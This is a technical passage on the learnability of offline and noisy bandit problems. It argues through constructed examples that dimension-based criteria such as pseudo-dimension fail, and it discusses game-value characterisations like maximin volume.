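A constructed example shows that offline learning does not require finite pseudo-dimension. Let the context x be drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and let there be two actions. The first always has reward 0.9. The second has reward 0 or 0.5, and its reward may switch between them any finite number of times as x goes from 0 to 1. For any finite set of contexts, F contains a function for every pattern of high and low rewards for the second action, so the pseudo-dimension of F is infinite. But the first action is best in every context under every function in F, so the learner can choose it without any data.

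If the reward of the first action is lowered to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the pseudo-dimension is still infinite, but the best action now depends on the context. However many records there are, some functions in F switch so often that the learner has no relevant data for most contexts. It can earn only about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.375 for the optimal policy. This class is therefore unlearnable, even though it is no harder to fit than the original class, which could be solved without any data. A characterisation of learnability has to consider how the functions determine the best action as well as how hard they are to fit.

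One could look for a better dimension, since this has worked in supervised learning. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023) gives a learnable class whose fat-shattering dimension is infinite. Fat-shattering dimension is a relative of pseudo-dimension that requires a margin around each threshold. The paper instead characterizes learnability with another dimension, also of finite character.

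For offline bandits with many arms, no such replacement is possible. The proof by Brukhim and colleagues works here with one change. The arm outside the finite set, which encodes the best arm in their proof, now gives reward 1, the highest possible, under every function. The dimension is still at least d, but the learner can pick this arm without any data. The argument holds with or without noise and for every data distribution, so it also rules out dimensions computed from the class and the data together, if a finite set of arms is enough to prove their lower bounds.

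The argument requires an arm outside the finite set, so a dimension could still decide learnability when there are few actions and many contexts. In classification with two labels, for example, each input is a context and each label is an action that has reward 1 if it is correct. The correct label can be inferred from every record, whichever action the record contains, so the offline problem is the same as supervised learning. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension then decides whether a learner can succeed for every distribution of contexts.

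### A game value instead of a dimension

Learnability has a complete characterisation for noisy bandits in which the learner chooses its queries, but it is defined by a game. The learner picks a probability distribution over the arms, and an opponent then picks a reward function from F. The learner's score is the probability that an arm drawn from its distribution is within Δ of the best. The maximin volume of F is the highest score the learner can guarantee.

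*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that with Gaussian noise of variance 1, a class is learnable if and only if this value is positive for every Δ > 0. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) proves the corresponding result for arbitrary noise. The easy direction is that a positive value implies learnability. If the value is 1/N, a few times N arms drawn from the learner's distribution probably include at least one good arm, and the learner can test them all.

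The maximin volume doesn't have finite character. In the example with a million arms, the volume is one in a million. Adding an arm that always pays 1 raises it to 1, so proving that the volume is small requires checking every arm.

The maximin volume determines whether a class is learnable but bounds the number of queries only loosely. If the volume is 1/N, the lower bound of Chen, Foster and colleagues is of order log N and their upper bound is of order N/Δ². For a million arms and a constant Δ, these are about 14 and a million. If Δ is below 1/2, adding the coded arm doesn't change the maximin volume, but with noise of standard deviation 1 it reduces the number of queries from the order of a million to about 10,000.

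The condition for learnability also depends on whether the reward function is fixed. In *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) let an adversary change it in every round. Learnability then requires the maximin volume to be positive for the convex hull of F, which contains all averages of functions in F. Suppose that one of arms 0 and 1 gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, while a hidden arm, one of infinitely many, gives 0.9. With a fixed reward function, the learner only has to try arms 0 and 1. If the adversary tosses a coin in each round to decide which of them gives 1, both average 0.5, and the learner has no way to find the hidden arm.

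With a fixed dataset, the learner can no longer choose its queries, so the game has to include the data. For a finite class with one state, we can work out the right game directly. Assume that the noise is the same for every arm, and put functions into the same group if they assign the same mean reward to every arm in the data. With enough records, the learner can identify the correct group, but it can never distinguish functions within a group. For a group G, it therefore faces a loss of

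min over ρ, max over g in G of { max over a of g(a) − E_ρ[g(a)] },

where ρ is a distribution over arms. The largest of these values over all groups is the loss that remains with unlimited data. F is learnable from the data if and only if each group has an arm that is best under all of its functions. Since this criterion applies to every pair of a finite class and a data distribution, it is pairwise necessary as well as sufficient.

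In the earlier bandit, the data contain only an arm worth 0.5, and the other arm is worth either 0.6 or 0.9. The game has value zero because the other arm is better either way. If the other arm is instead worth 0.6 or 0.4, the value is 0.05, which the learner achieves by tossing a coin to choose between the arms. The lack of data on the other arm therefore matters only in the second game.

The criterion fails for infinite classes. Suppose arm 0 encodes which of infinitely many arms is best, and the data contain arm 0. Each group then has only one function, so every group has value zero. But with noise, no finite number of records is enough for the whole class, because the codes lie arbitrarily close together. A similar problem arises in large finite environments, such as the construction with planted states, where only unlimited data would be sure to reveal the answer. The opponent must therefore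 be allowed to choose any environment that n records can't reliably rule out, so the value of the game depends on n.

The smallest worst-case loss achievable from n records is the value of a game between learner and environment, and by definition it determines learnability. Another game value is useful only if it is easier to calculate. The offline decision-estimation coefficient is simpler in one respect, because it reduces the data to a set of plausible value functions. With one state, this loses little information, because a value function fixes all the mean rewards. With several steps, it discards information in the recorded transitions, so the coefficient can stay large even when learning is easy. Liu, Snyder and Wei use the coefficient mainly to find new cases in which learning is possible.
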